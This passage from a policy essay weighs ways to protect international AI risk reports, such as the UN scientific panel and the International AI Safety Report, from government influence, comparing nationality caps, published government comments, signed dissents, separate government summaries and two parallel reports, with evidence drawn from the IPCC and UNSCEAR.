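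The document sorts research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. People can agree to study how to shut down a misbehaving AI system even if they disagree about whether one will cause a catastrophe. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article from Singapore on the OECD's AI site, describes the aim as making AI tools "safe, reliable, and aligned with human values", which is much milder language than "unacceptable risks to humanity".

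The Singapore text may be milder because a list of research priorities has less need to describe disasters, rather than because governments softened it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still involves governments. Its contributors include staff of India's technology ministry, the EU AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety or security institutes, alongside researchers from the Shanghai AI Lab and campaigners.

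### Open calls and caps per country

An open call lets scientists apply even if their government would never nominate them, and a cap on members per country stops any one country from filling the panel. The UN panel shows that both can work.

The main drawback is that a cap limits the number of experts from the two countries with the most relevant experience. It may also count experts toward the wrong country. Crippa and Bayer argue that authors' careers tie them more to the country where they work than to the country where they were born. The IPCC's 2022 mitigation report had 237 authors, and 182 were citizens of the country they worked in. For the other 55, or 23%, a cap on nationality would have counted a different country from the one where they worked. The UN panel's rules would allow ten experts from ten different European countries who all work at different American universities.

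A second cap, based on the country where members work, would fix this, but it would exclude more of the people who know the most advanced systems. Publishing each member's employer and nominator would have a smaller drawback, and IPBES already publishes nominators.

There is little evidence that changing the mix of countries changes the findings. UNSCEAR's second Fukushima report, which had no Japanese drafters, was no more alarming than the first. But a panel without a cap might lose the trust of countries with few members, even if its findings were the same.

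### Rules for handling government comments

Publishing every government comment and the reply to it would let outsiders see what governments wanted. The IPCC already does this for thousands of comments, so the workload is manageable. The UK government's rules for the AI Safety Report call for a process that is "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality, but the report's organisers have not published the advisers' comments.

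Governments' comments on AI risk are especially hard to publish because they might describe a classified test or explain which step of making a pathogen an AI model can help with. The organisers could withhold such details but still publish which government commented, on which passage, and whether the writers changed it.

Publishing comments helps researchers detect influence, but it may not do much to prevent it. Crippa and Bayer found possible favouritism at the IPCC, where everyone knew that the comments would become public. They also argue that an author can impress her government more easily if officials can see that she accepted its comment. The whole team should therefore reply collectively, without identifying who made each decision.

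Another option is to bar authors from handling comments from the government of the country where they work. If the IPCC result applied to AI, two Americans on a team of 40 (5% of the team) would raise an American comment's chance of acceptance by about 3.5 percentage points, while two on a team of six would raise it by about 20 points. Panels usually divide into small teams, so this rule could matter even with a strict cap on members.

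But the IPCC pattern may only reflect better-informed comments. A strict ban could also exclude the one author who understands a technical comment. The team could let that author explain the comment and leave the decision to others, with little downside. In the AI Safety Report, the rule would also have to cover Bengio, who works in Canada and has the final say on the text. Someone else could decide on Canada's comments.

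### Signed dissents

A signed dissent shows readers who disagreed and why, which is why UNSCEAR's 1958 footnotes are still useful. Having to sign can also discourage weak objections, as it did when Saudi Arabia objected at the IPCC in 1995.

Signatures seem clearly worthwhile for governments. A government can still use a dissent to dismiss the report, but it could dismiss the report in a press release anyway.

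Scientists take a greater risk when they sign their views. A Chinese member who thinks her panel has understated the danger from Chinese models may not want to say so under her own name, and an American who depends on federal funding could have a similar problem. Requiring signatures might therefore hide the disagreements that readers most need to know about.

The panel could also usefully ask each member to estimate anonymously how likely it is that people will lose control of an AI system within ten years and at least a million will die as a result, then publish the full range of answers. Ressa's remark that the UN report was "the floor of our concern" suggests that many members were more worried than the agreed text indicated. The estimates would be very rough, and a headline might make them look more scientific than they are. But policymakers would at least learn whether most members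 thought the chance was nearer 0.1% or 10%.

### A scientists' report and a government summary

Governments could also approve a separate summary while leaving the scientists' report unchanged. The IPCC comes close to this, but most readers see only the summary.

The autumn talks suggest that the United States and China might approve little more than a statement that AI has risks and benefits and should remain under human control. A government-approved summary of the UN panel's July report might omit the finding that reliable methods of control "are lacking". If negotiations lasted six months, the summary might also describe AI systems that companies had already replaced.

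In return, governments would find it harder to dispute findings they had approved, but the American response to the IPCC's 2018 summary suggests this benefit is limited.

If governments want their own summary, the scientists should publish theirs first, and no rule should allow anyone to change the full report to match the government version. Readers could then compare the two summaries and see what governments had removed. Governments that could not agree on a summary could publish separate responses without delaying the scientists' report.

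### Two parallel reports

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues, researchers mostly from Carnegie and Oxford, proposed two reports. The UN would lead one on a broad range of AI issues, with member states closely involved. Independent scientists would write the other every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Its possible hosts included the OECD, the network of AI safety institutes and the International Science Council, an association of scientific organisations.

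The case for splitting the work has become stronger since then. The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue in summer 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions before the event. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Experts writing a single report for governments would have good reason to spend most of it on access to AI. The UN panel's July report already gave loss of control far less space than the AI Safety Report did.

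Producing two reports costs more than producing one, and both need experts from the same small group. Governments can also cite whichever report suits them. But if one report gave a much weaker warning than the other, readers would have reason to ask why, and a government would have to influence both to hide a finding.

Governments could also put pressure on authors they did not nominate. Bayer and Crippa cite the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, which ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company there. Governments including China's pressed for changes to the rankings, and irregularities appeared in the data for 2018 and 2020. The organization hosting an AI risk report needs secure funding and enough independence to refuse such requests, which may be hard for an AI safety institute that answers to a single government.

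The UN panel now covers AI broadly and the AI Safety Report concentrates on emerging risks, which is close to the 2024 proposal. The largest departure is that Bengio leads the report and also co-chairs the panel. His experience may help the two projects avoid duplication, but his holding both roles makes them less useful as checks on each other. Appointing a different chair for one of them would be an easy improvement.
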